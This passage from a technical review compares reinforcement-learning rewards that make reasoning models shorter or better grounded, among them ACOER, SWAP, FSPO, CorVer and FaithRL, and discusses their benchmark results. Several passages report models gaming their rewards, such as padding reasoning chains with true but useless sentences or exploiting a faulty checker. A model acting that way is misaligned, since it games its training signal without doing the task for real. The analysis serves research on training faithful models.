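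Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to right answers and compares their length with a moving average for recent right answers. It lowers the bonus when accuracy falls by two points or more, and otherwise raises it gradually. The trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500, almost as high as before, and used 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels, its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, which means it solved five fewer of the 134 problems.

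Other researchers have found similar safeguards useful. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Short-RL, which penalises length only in correct answers and can switch the penalty off when accuracy drops. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), GRPO-λ applies its length penalty only to questions that the model already answers reliably.

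Collapse can be easy to miss. The first β = 0 run, which Lee and colleagues call stable, lost only 4.4 points on MATH-500, but its score fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on the harder OlympiadBench and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. A hallucination test could also fail to detect collapse, because a model that writes very little also writes few unsupported steps.

### SWAP: penalising steps that don't help

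All of the rewards above give one score to the whole chain, so they press equally on its useful and useless parts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distribute the penalty among individual steps. Their method, SWAP, cuts the chain into blocks of about 350 tokens and treats each block as a step. After each step k, it calculates how likely the model would be to give the right answer a* at that point:

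ℓₖ = log P(a* | question, steps 1 … k) / (number of tokens in a*)

The step's gain is gₖ = ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁. SWAP also gives the step a progress reward, Δₖ, which is the amount by which ℓₖ exceeds its highest earlier value, or 0 if it doesn't. The model therefore gets no credit for losing confidence in the right answer and then regaining it.

The length target is the median length of the right answers in the group, so it rises with difficulty. A chain that exceeds the target by 40% gets a total penalty P of 0.4. SWAP divides this among the steps in proportion to exp(−gₖ/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the penalty more heavily on the steps with the lowest gains. If wₖ is a step's share, its reward is

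rₖ = Δₖ − P · wₖ.

SWAP then normalises the step rewards and credits each token with the sum of the rewards from its own step to the end of the chain. It rescales the result, multiplies it by 0.3 and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage, but only when the final answer is right.

The Curie chain shows that this measure of usefulness ignores whether the passage supports a step. Each sentence in the chain counts as a step, and one gives Curie's birthplace, which is true but not in the passage. Suppose P is 0.4, τ is 0.2, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 before it starts reasoning.

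| Step | Probability of "yes" afterwards | Gain | Share of penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 19% | +0.11 |
| Curie's first Nobel Prize was in 1911 (false) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 6% | +0.38 |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.90 | 0 | 46% | −0.19 |
| 1889 is earlier than 1911 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 29% | −0.02 |

The false date earns the highest reward because it makes the right answer much more likely. The true date, 1903, would presumably have done so equally well, so SWAP would not reward it more. SWAP discourages the ungrounded remark about Warsaw only because the remark doesn't help answer the question. It would also discourage an irrelevant quotation from the passage, so it gives little incentive to pad a chain with evidence, unlike SCM-GRPO's structure reward.

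Li and colleagues tested the parts of SWAP on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows average accuracy and length over six tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward | Length penalty | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Outcome | on the whole chain | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Step | none | 40.9 | 5,205 |
| Outcome and step | none | 45.7 | 6,613 |
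| Outcome and step | fixed amount per step | 42.7 | 2,930 |
| Outcome and step | spread evenly over steps | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| Outcome and step | more on low-gain steps (SWAP) | 46.5 | 4,367 |

Directing the penalty at low-gain steps used 21% fewer tokens than spreading it evenly. The accuracy difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean much. Most of the accuracy gain came from combining the outcome and step rewards, which reached 45.7% with no length penalty. The fixed penalty per step shortened chains the most but lost nearly all of that gain. On AIME 2024, it scored 25.2%, compared with 34.0% for SWAP.

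The table has no run with only an outcome reward and no length penalty. Li and colleagues made that comparison on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where ordinary GRPO averaged 77.4% with 6,975 tokens and SWAP averaged 77.6% with 4,324. On that model, SWAP mainly reduced the number of tokens.

They also checked whether the steps SWAP protects are useful. In 570 correct chains, they deleted one late step at a time and let the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points after they removed a high-scoring step, 5.5 after a random one and 1.3 after a low-scoring one. This is good evidence that SWAP can identify steps the model relies on, but they didn't check whether those steps were true.

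The size of a step also matters. When Li and colleagues used sentences instead of 350-token blocks, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 79.3%. They suggest that the importance of such small fragments is hard to estimate.

### Accuracy instead of hallucination

The papers on L1, INTELLECT-2, Med-U1, Video-R1, CARE, ACOER, SWAP and Arora and Zanette's method report accuracy and length, usually on mathematics. None of them reports a hallucination rate or checks whether individual steps are true or grounded.

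Zhang and colleagues come closest to making a claim about hallucination. When they varied the requested length for their 3-billion-parameter medical model, it performed best on most tasks at around 512 tokens, and longer reasoning reduced accuracy on one of the easier tests. They suggest that too much reasoning may amplify inconsistencies and hallucinations. This is a reasonable guess, but they measured only the answers. They also say they tried too few lengths to be sure that 512 is best.

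There is some evidence on factual questions. Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 only on mathematics, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. L1 approached or matched the accuracy of the comparison model without length control. Longer budgets helped less consistently than in mathematics, probably because recalling a fact requires little reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that training on mathematics alone shortened responses to science and commonsense questions with minimal loss of accuracy.

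These results suggest that training for brevity needn't greatly reduce a model's knowledge. They provide little evidence about hallucination, because a model taking a standard multiple-choice test is expected to guess when it lacks the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, hallucination changed mostly because models declined to answer more or less often. The length rewards here give a model no incentive to decline. Under L1-Max or Arora and Zanette's reward, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Where wrong answers also lose reward for length, a brief refusal scores higher than a long wrong answer, but a guess as brief as the refusal scores at least as well, and higher when it is right.

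## FSPO: checking each sentence without a length term

Factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) checks every sentence of a chain against evidence, without a length term. This check distinguishes a chain with a true date from one with a false date, which the length rewards in the previous section can't do. Li and Ng (2025) presented FSPO at NeurIPS in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The details below are from an earlier version of the paper, *The Hallucination Dilemma*.

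### Twelve models and 200 failures

Li and Ng first compared six reasoning models with six chat models from the same families on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In both, another language model judges whether each answer is truthful. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions, and the tested model has to pick the correct answer from two candidates.

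The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the six pairs, followed by two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested but didn't include in this comparison.

| Chat model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
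| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning significantly increases hallucination, but only two of their six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with it. The other four were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains. OpenAI's o1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, did better than GPT-4o on every test.

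The imitating models' scores are also too low to take at face value. Random picking would score 50% on HaluEval-QA, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%. A model that gave usable answers could score that far below chance only by identifying the right answer and picking the wrong one, so most of this model's outputs probably contained no usable answer.

DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to dismiss. Yao and colleagues compared the same two DeepSeek models and found R1 more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Those tests measure factual recall, while TruthfulQA uses questions that invite popular errors and HaluEval-QA includes a wrong answer the model can choose. Long reasoning may help with recall and still make a model more likely to accept a plausible falsehood, though neither paper tests this.

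To find out what went wrong, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. The most common fault was an error in the reasoning, followed by answers that didn't match correct reasoning, and then "overthinking", where R1 had what it needed for the right answer but kept reasoning and reached the wrong one. A few outputs were incomplete or otherwise unusable.

They suggest that outcome rewards are to blame, because these rewards don't depend on the intermediate steps. The 200 responses are an odd sample for testing that idea, because all of them ended in a wrong answer, which an outcome reward would have penalised in training. An outcome reward reinforces false steps only when the chain reaches the right answer, and the sample excluded such chains.

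### Three theorems about right-or-wrong rewards

Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation, in three theorems about outcome rewards.

The first concerns the gradient, which is the direction and size of a training update. The variance of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. It is therefore largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p does, although Li and Ng say that it is extremely high when p is small. Their proof does support the claim that the gradient becomes noisier relative to its average as p falls. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Training on very hard questions is therefore unstable, which could slow learning, but the theorem does not link this instability to hallucination.

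The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Li and Ng assume that training must keep giving every unexplored output some minimum probability, since otherwise the model might never find a right answer. Under this assumption, entropy can't fall to zero. But an outcome reward doesn't enforce this minimum, and in practice entropy often falls too far. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) lists "entropy collapse" among the known problems of GRPO.

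Li and Ng link high entropy to hallucination only informally, stating that more exploration makes hallucinated outputs more likely. But a model can have high entropy because it words the same true statement in many ways, and a model that always repeats the same false statement has low entropy.

The third theorem is that a model which always gives the same wrong answer can't learn from its mistake, because every attempt scores 0 and the gradient is therefore zero. This is correct and also applies to GRPO, where equal rewards produce zero advantages. It explains how an existing error could persist through training, but not why training would make errors more common.

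The false date in the first section is a simpler argument for checking steps, because it requires no assumptions about variance or entropy.

### Scoring sentences and changing signs

FSPO treats each sentence of a chain as a step. An entailment checker, HHEM-2.1, compares the sentence with passages from Wikipedia, and the sentence scores

- +1 if the passages support it,
- 0 if they are neutral, as with "Wait" or a fact that they don't mention,
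- −1 if they contradict it.

The reward for a chain of N sentences is the answer score plus the mean sentence score:

R = R_answer + (1/N) · Σ R_factuality(zⱼ)

R_answer is the outcome reward (1 or 0), and zⱼ is the j-th sentence. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way, and FSPO then adjusts them. It flips the advantage's sign for tokens in contradicted sentences if the chain's advantage is positive, and for tokens in supported sentences if it is negative. All other tokens keep the chain's advantage.

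Suppose four chains for the Curie question each contain the tower's opening date, a date for Curie's first Nobel Prize and a conclusion that the checker scores as neutral. Chains 1 and 3 have the true prize date, and chains 2 and 4 have the false one.

| Chain | Reward | Chain's advantage | Tower date | Prize date | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: true date, right answer | 1.67 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
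| 2: false date, right answer | 1.00 | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| 3: true date, wrong answer | 0.67 | −0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 4: false date, wrong answer | 0.00 | −1.39 | +1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

FSPO makes the false date in chain 2 less likely, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforced it.

The sizes of the advantages make less sense than their signs. All four chains contain the same sentence about the tower, yet FSPO reinforces it five times as strongly in the best and worst chains as in the two middling ones. This happens because FSPO changes only the sign of a sentence's advantage, while the size still depends on how far the whole chain's reward is from the group's average.

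FSPO also doesn't quite solve the problem in the third theorem. Li and Ng say that a supported or contradicted sentence guarantees a non-zero advantage even when the answer is wrong. But if a model always writes the same output, every chain has the same sentence scores and the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and changing their signs has no effect. FSPO helps only if the chains differ in how well the evidence supports them.

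When every answer in a group is wrong, grounding alone determines the update. The sentence term is also large in groups with both right and wrong answers. A wrong answer after a fully supported chain scores 1, the same as a right answer after a chain whose supported and contradicted sentences cancel out. SCM-GRPO's structure term is probably much smaller relative to its reward for a correct verdict.

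### The mean as a measure of density

FSPO averages the sentence scores, so it rewards a high proportion of supported sentences. Suppose a chain has four supported sentences, one contradicted and five neutral. Its mean score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. Without the neutral sentences, it would be (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The reward therefore discourages filler without counting tokens, and it does not penalize a long chain if the evidence supports every sentence.

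Unlike SCM-GRPO's difference between evidence and inference, the mean doesn't rise when a chain doubles in length but keeps the same mix of sentences. Padding can still raise it, though. Adding five copies of a supported sentence to the five-sentence chain raises its mean from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the contradicted sentence is still there.

The mean can also discourage useful reasoning. If a model writes "Perhaps it was 1911" and corrects itself in the next sentence, the first sentence may still score −1. An inference scores 0 if the checker can't verify it, so a chain that only restates facts may score higher than one that combines them.

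The strength of these pressures depends on how FSPO converts HHEM-2.1's output into the three labels its formula needs, which Li and Ng don't explain. HHEM-2.1 produces a single score from 0 (no support in the passage) to 1 (full support). A low score could mean that the passage contradicts the sentence or that the passage doesn't mention what the sentence says. If FSPO treats every low score as a contradiction, then "Wait" scores −1, and the ten-sentence chain above scores (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2 instead of 0.3. Filler would then lower the chain's score far more, and true statements missing from the passages would count as errors.

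The checker also makes many mistakes. In *Hallucination Detection*, HHEM's maker, Vectara, tested the open version of 2.1 on summaries from the RAGTruth benchmark. That version caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries, regardless of how long the source texts were. Vectara sells a newer version and benefits from making the old one look bad, and single sentences may be easier to judge than whole summaries. Still, a checker that accepts many false statements would also reward them in training.

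### Results on three hallucination tests

Li and Ng trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 multi-hop questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The multi-hop questions came from the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA datasets, which include the relevant Wikipedia passages. The mathematics problems had no passages, so the models trained on them with ordinary GRPO. The prompts in the paper contain only the question, which suggests that the checker saw the passages and the model did not. If so, FSPO trains a model to recall supported facts, whereas SCM-GRPO trains it to extract them from documents.

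| Before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Checking sentences can't account for all of these large gains. MATH-500 scores rose by 23 to 40 points, even though the mathematics training didn't use the checker. The models must have learned something more general, such as how to finish a chain of reasoning and give an answer in the right format, which would also help on the hallucination tests. The HalluQA results also suggest this, because its questions are in Chinese and the open version of HHEM-2.1 handles only English.

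HaluEval-QA shows the largest gain for all three models. It draws its questions from HotpotQA, so it is also the test closest to the training data. The base model started near the 50% expected from random picking, while the trained model's 83.0% shows that it could tell many true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model can improve its score by saying less. Li and Ng don't report how informative the answers were.

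Their ablation is a better test of the method because it compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same questions and problems. The first is ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward, and the second adds the mean sentence score to that reward but doesn't change any signs. The third is full FSPO, which did best on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. Li and Ng show the results only as curves over training, and both tests grade only the final answers.

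HaluEval-QA accuracy improved as the number of factual questions rose from 1,000 to 2,000, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. Li and Ng take this as a sign that FSPO needs little data. It could also mean that the models eventually learned to satisfy a faulty checker, which would be reward gaming.

### Better grounding at the same length

In the comparison most relevant to SCM-GRPO, Li and Ng examined the reasoning chains, tracking average response length and a factuality score during training with FSPO and with ordinary GRPO. The lengths were similar, but FSPO's factuality scores were significantly higher.

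This suggests that grounding can improve without shorter chains. Under FSPO's reward, the model could have raised its score by deleting filler, which would have made its responses shorter than GRPO's. They weren't shorter, so the model must mostly have changed what its sentences said. (It could also have joined filler to supported sentences, which reduces N but not the number of tokens.) If a method can reduce unsupported steps at a constant length, a length penalty isn't necessary for that, although it might still help.

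But Li and Ng don't say what produced the factuality score. If it was HHEM-2.1, FSPO was trained to raise the same score that the comparison uses. A higher score would then show that training raised its target, but the sentences might be no truer than before. *GRACE* (2026), a later benchmark for step-by-step reasoning over a supplied text, avoids this problem. In its experiments, a small Qwen3-4B model supplies the step reward during training, and Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model from a newer generation, judges the finished chains. The two judges may make some of the same mistakes, but a model can't score well just by exploiting the quirks of the one that trained it.

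### A retest on factual questions

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, retested FSPO as a baseline for their own method, CorVer. They trained four models to answer factual questions from memory and averaged their accuracy over five tests, including TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. FSPO improved on the untrained models by only 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points.

The two papers have one model in common, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and Ng report that its TruthfulQA score rose from 26.4% to 41.1%, while Fan and colleagues report a rise from 46.3% to 47.6%. The two groups trained the model and graded its answers differently, so the smaller gain is not a failed replication. The untrained model also scored about 20 points higher in Fan and colleagues' study, which left much less room for gains from format alone.

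Fan and colleagues also trained the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, with rewards only for a correct answer and good formatting. It averaged 32.6% over the five tests, compared with 33.4% for FSPO and 30.3% before training, so checking sentences may have added less than a point. FSPO did better when they trained it separately on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The share of exactly right answers rose in seven of eight cases, by 2 to 16 points, but they report no ordinary GRPO run on those datasets. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from its own method than from FSPO on small models.

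CorVer replaces the entailment checker with a test that needs much less compute. It finds the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often they occur near each other in Wikipedia. It gives a small reward for frequent pairs and a penalty for absent ones. The test is crude, since "Curie" and "1911" often occur together whether or not the sentence about them is true. But in a check of 700 sentences, 81% of those with a count of at least 20 were correct, compared with only 24% of those with a count of zero. CorVer's average on Llama-3.2-3B was 37.7%. Training the two Qwen3 models took under two hours on average with CorVer, compared with ten with FSPO.

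CorVer also provides separate support for one part of FSPO's design, treating sentences in the same chain differently. When Fan and colleagues gave every token in a response the average of that response's sentence rewards, CorVer's average accuracy fell from 37.7% to 35.5%.

They then checked the reasoning of Llama-3.2-3B with a tool not used in training. The share of stated facts that the tool's evidence supported rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, while the number of facts per response rose from 1.54 to 1.70. These figures imply about 0.25 unsupported facts per response both before and after training. CorVer therefore raised the share of supported facts by adding more of them, without reducing the number of unsupported ones. Li and Ng don't report the counts that would show whether the same is true of FSPO.

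### Step rewards that had no effect

Liu, Dhole and colleagues report a much more discouraging result from deductive reasoning. They gave small models long puzzles, half of which they had made unsolvable by removing or altering necessary information. In one dataset, the puzzles are chains of equations about restaurant prices, and the model should answer "Unknown" if it can't work out the price. In the other, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules.

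They tried many kinds of step reward, splitting chains into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately and in combination. The scores came from a language model acting as judge, from comparing intermediate values with the correct ones, or from the model's own entropy. None of these rewards helped any of the three models on either dataset.

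A noisy checker can't explain all of these failures, because comparing a price with the correct price is about as reliable as a check can be. A more likely reason is that correct steps in these puzzles are often useless. The price puzzles contain many irrelevant equations, so a model can calculate one correct price after another without getting closer to the answer. FSPO can also reward supported sentences that don't help answer the question, but its training questions need only a few facts, so most supported sentences are probably relevant.

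The models were also stuck in the way the third theorem describes. After ordinary GRPO, all three answered "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right for exactly half of them. In this case, the models became too cautious instead of hallucinating. Adding a complete correct chain to every group during training got them unstuck, and so did starting with easier puzzles. With a correct chain in every group, the largest of the three models solved 65.7% of the price puzzles, and a smaller but newer one solved 99.3%.

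The negative result has limits. Liu, Dhole and colleagues give no figures for the step rewards, their GRPO training also included a length penalty, and they don't report trying FSPO's change of sign. Still, their experience suggests that checking steps works best when a model can already reach some right answers and mainly needs to get its facts right.

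## FaithRL (Nie et al.): penalising unsupported and repeated steps

FaithRL, like FSPO, checks each sentence of a reasoning chain against a text. It also restarts chains at their first unsupported sentence and penalises repetition. Nie and colleagues introduced it in February 2026 in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, and later revised the method and the results. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) published an unrelated method, also called FaithRL, that same February.

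Nie and colleagues work with small reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains. The task is open-book question answering, in which the model must answer using only a given passage. FaithRL therefore targets faithfulness hallucinations.

### Faithful answers after unfaithful chains

Nie et al. first examined the untrained model on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the article supported each final answer and each sentence of the reasoning chain. The answers were faithful 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of the chains had no unfaithful sentences.

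The 6% figure makes the chains look worse than they are. A single unfaithful sentence fails a chain, so long chains fail easily. If each sentence independently had an 80% chance of being faithful, a chain of 12 sentences would pass only 7% of the time. The judge also saw each sentence without the question or the surrounding sentences, so it may have rejected some that make sense only in context. Many of the sentences also have little to do with the answer.

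Nie and colleagues found the sentences that matter by removing them one at a time and measuring how much less likely the answer became. They took the sentence with the largest effect, found the earlier sentence it depended on most, and continued back to the article. They call the result the key reasoning path. In 39.11% of chains, this path contained no unfaithful sentence.

Most of the rise from 6% to 39% probably comes from checking fewer sentences. In chains that led to right answers, 21.0% of all sentences were unfaithful, compared with 19.3% of those on the key path, so the key-path sentences were hardly more reliable than the rest. If one sentence in five is unfaithful, every sentence in a four-sentence path would be faithful 41% of the time.

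Nie et al. then tested whether these errors cause problems on other questions. They collected chains that had unfaithful sentences but reached the right answer, and had GPT-5.2 write five new questions based on each chain's errors, all answerable from the same article. They asked the model each question five times and kept the question with the most errors. On the resulting set, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers in 59.48% of cases, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in 48.75%.

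The test can't establish Nie and colleagues' conclusion that false steps lead to wrong answers. GPT-5.2 was told to add distractors and make the right answer depend on at least two clarifying facts, so the questions would be hard even for a model that had made no earlier mistake. A comparison with equally hard questions based on sound steps would show how much the false steps contribute to wrong answers.

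Keeping the worst of five questions also raises the error rate. Suppose the smaller model had a 32.6% chance of failing each new question, the same as on ordinary NewsQA questions. It would still fail about 57% of its five attempts on the worst question by chance alone. If the 59.48% comes from the same attempts used to select the questions, it is barely higher than that 57%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same calculation gives only 23%, so the new questions really were harder for that model.

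The stronger evidence comes from ordinary GRPO, where the share of faithful answers rose during training while the share of faithful key paths fell. *Reason-KE++* (2026) describes a similar split in reasoning from edited facts. Training on the outcome alone raised final accuracy, but accuracy on the intermediate steps was only 19%.

### Scoring sentences and restarting chains

FaithRL uses the same entailment checker as FSPO, HHEM-2.1. A sentence scores +1 if the passage supports it and −1 otherwise. What happens next depends on the answer:

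- If the answer is right, the tokens in each sentence receive that sentence's score, less any penalty for repetition.
- If the answer is wrong, every token in the chain receives −1.

The tokens of the answer itself always receive +1 or −1, depending on whether it is right.

In the Curie chain that reaches the right answer, the tower's opening date gets +1 and the false prize date gets −1. If the chain had reached the wrong answer, both would get −1, whereas FSPO would still reinforce the tower date. FaithRL can therefore penalise true sentences, but a model can't earn reward for a well-supported chain that leads to a wrong answer.

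FaithRL's formula also has no neutral score. A step such as "Let me compare the two dates" contains no claim that a passage could support, so it may get −1, which makes restating the passage the safest way to score well.

The other main part of the method is resampling. For each question, the model first writes eight chains. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the training program cuts the chain just before it and has the model continue from there. Both the original chain and the new one go into the group. If a chain has no unsupported sentence, the model writes another from scratch, so every group has 16 chains.

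For the Curie question, the model would keep its sentence about the tower and generate a new ending from the prize date onward. Suppose the original chain scores 0.2 and the new one scores 0.8. The tower sentence appears in both, so it receives 0.5 on average. The old ending is 0.3 below that average and the new ending is 0.3 above it, so training favours the new ending without penalising the tower sentence. Ordinary GRPO instead compares whole chains, which may differ from the first word.

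In this example, resampling depends on the sentence scores. Both endings answer yes, so an outcome reward would be 1 for both the old ending and the new one.

### True sentences that add nothing

A supported sentence earns +1 for each of its tokens, so the model can earn more reward by writing more supported sentences. This is the same weakness as evidence padding in SCM-GRPO, and FaithRL has a recorded case of it.

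Nie and colleagues show a chain of nearly fifty sentences from training, produced for the question of whether the director of *Wild City* or *Codine* was born earlier. It recounts the career of Ringo Lam, who directed *Wild City*, then repeats that Lam directed one film and Henri Colpi the other, and that this "aligns" with the information provided. Nearly all the facts in the chain are true, although it gives Colpi's dates of birth and death as the years when he was active. Both birth dates appear, 1921 for Colpi and 1955 for Lam, but the model never compares them or reaches an answer.

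Their first remedy was a length reward. For the j-th sentence, the penalties were

R_sent = −λ_s · max(0, j − L_s)

R_tok = −λ_t · max(0, n − L_t),

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, L_s and L_t are limits, and λ_s and λ_t set the size of the penalties. The first version of FaithRL therefore combined an evidence check with a length term, as SCM-GRPO tries to do, but with upper limits only. With neither penalty, outputs became so long that training collapsed.

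A limit on the number of sentences penalises a necessary late sentence as much as a useless one. The revised version penalises repetition instead. It compares each sentence with the earlier ones using an embedding model, which converts sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

The simplest version of this penalty subtracts 0.2 from a sentence's reward for every earlier sentence whose similarity to it exceeds 0.90, so the penalty can grow as the chain gets longer. Suppose a chain compares the birth dates of ten directors in ten sentences, and every pair of sentences exceeds the threshold. The second sentence loses 0.2, the third 0.4 and the tenth 1.8, for a total of 9 across the chain. From the seventh sentence on, the penalty is larger than the +1 a supported sentence can receive, even though every sentence adds a new date.

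FaithRL uses a milder rule. For each sentence, it finds the most similar earlier sentence, called the anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.90, the penalty is 0.2 times the number of sentences so far, including the current one, that have matched the same anchor. If each of the ten sentences is most similar to the one just before it, every anchor is different and the total penalty is only 1.8. But if the other nine are all most similar to the first, the total is 9 again.

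Nie and colleagues applied both rules to chains from training that had triggered a penalty. The simple rule gave a larger penalty in 71% of the chains with over 500 tokens, but in only 21% of the whole set. On NewsQA, faithfulness was 80.84% with the anchor rule and 79.96% with the simple rule, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

A model can still pad a chain in some ways under the anchor rule. If it keeps slightly rewording its previous sentence, it loses 0.2 each time and keeps the other 0.8. Sentences about different irrelevant facts are not penalised, because they don't resemble one another. Much of the account of Lam's career would probably escape the penalty for the same reason.

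### Results on five question sets

Nie and colleagues trained on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested on NewsQA, SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They supplied the passages in every case. The table shows averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The untrained model's accuracy is from the first version of the paper, and all other figures are from the revised version.

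| | Faithfulness (%) | Accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.20 | 44.87 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 77.29 | 38.71 |
| FSPO | 69.50 | 54.17 |
| FaithRL | 79.77 | 62.28 |

Faithfulness is the share of final answers that Qwen3-32B judged to be supported by the passage. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match those of the stored answer.

FaithRL has the best score on both measures. It leads GRPO by only 2.5 points in faithfulness but by nearly 24 in accuracy, mostly because GRPO did so badly. Strangely, the GRPO model became less accurate while training on a reward for right answers. The wording of its answers may be part of the reason. If the stored answer is "1903" and the model writes "Curie received it in 1903", the answer is right and faithful but its F1 is only 33%. We would expect a model that has learned to answer at length to have high faithfulness and low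 F1.

The first version of the paper has results for two Qwen3 models, which had less room to improve. FaithRL raised faithfulness from 81.3% to 84.4% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 90.1% to 92.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Size mattered more than training in the DeepSeek family. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was faithful on 87.2% of NewsQA questions, compared with 80.8% for the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

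#### Fewer unfaithful sentences in the chain

Nie and colleagues also measured hallucination in the reasoning chains, which few of the other studies did. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful sentences on NewsQA, from the first version.

| | Chains with right answers | Chains with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before → after | 21.03 → 6.09 | 40.64 → 10.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after | 8.26 → 5.11 | 19.72 → 12.04 |

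This is good evidence that unsupported steps became rarer. Qwen3-32B judged the sentences, while HHEM-2.1 supplied the rewards, so the model can't have improved just by exploiting HHEM's mistakes. Padding could lower these percentages without removing any errors, but it is less likely to affect the rate on the key path, because useless sentences shouldn't be on that path. That rate fell by about as much, from 19.3% to 5.4% in the smaller model's chains with right answers.

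On the questions that GPT-5.2 wrote, FaithRL's answers were faithful 69.3% of the time, compared with 52.9% for GRPO, 44.5% for FSPO and 40.5% for the untrained model. The comparison with the untrained model is unfair, because Nie et al. chose these questions for the errors that it made. Comparing the trained models is fairer, and FaithRL's lead over GRPO here is about twice its lead on ordinary NewsQA questions.

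#### A second retest of FSPO

Nie and colleagues retested FSPO under different conditions. They gave the passages to both the model and the checker, whereas Li and Ng appear to have shown them only to the checker. FSPO raised the smallest DeepSeek model's accuracy by about 9 points and its faithfulness by 3. In the paper's first version, FSPO changed the two Qwen3 models' faithfulness by less than a point.

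They also ran the DeepSeek model on two of the tests that Li and Ng used. FSPO raised its TruthfulQA score from 34.6% to 37.1% and its HaluEval-QA score from 45.9% to 48.9%. Like the gains in Fan and colleagues' retest, these are much smaller than Li and Ng's original gains, which were on larger models.

FaithRL did slightly better on these two tests, scoring 39.7% and 50.1%. Its gains in mathematics were larger, from 71.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 75.6% to 85.8% on grade-school problems. As with FSPO, the mathematics gains suggest a more general change, in this case perhaps less repetition.

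### Which part was responsible

Removing resampling reduced faithfulness much more in the revised version of the paper than in the first. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average faithfulness fell from 81.0% to 78.6% in the first version and from 79.8% to 67.2% in the revised one. The latter score is only a point above the untrained model and ten points below ordinary GRPO. FSPO, which also scores sentences but doesn't resample, scored below GRPO too. In the revised method, scoring sentences did little for the faithfulness of the answers unless the model could also retry from the point of the error.

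The length limits may have partly caused this effect in the first version. The table shows what happened when Nie and colleagues removed parts of that version.

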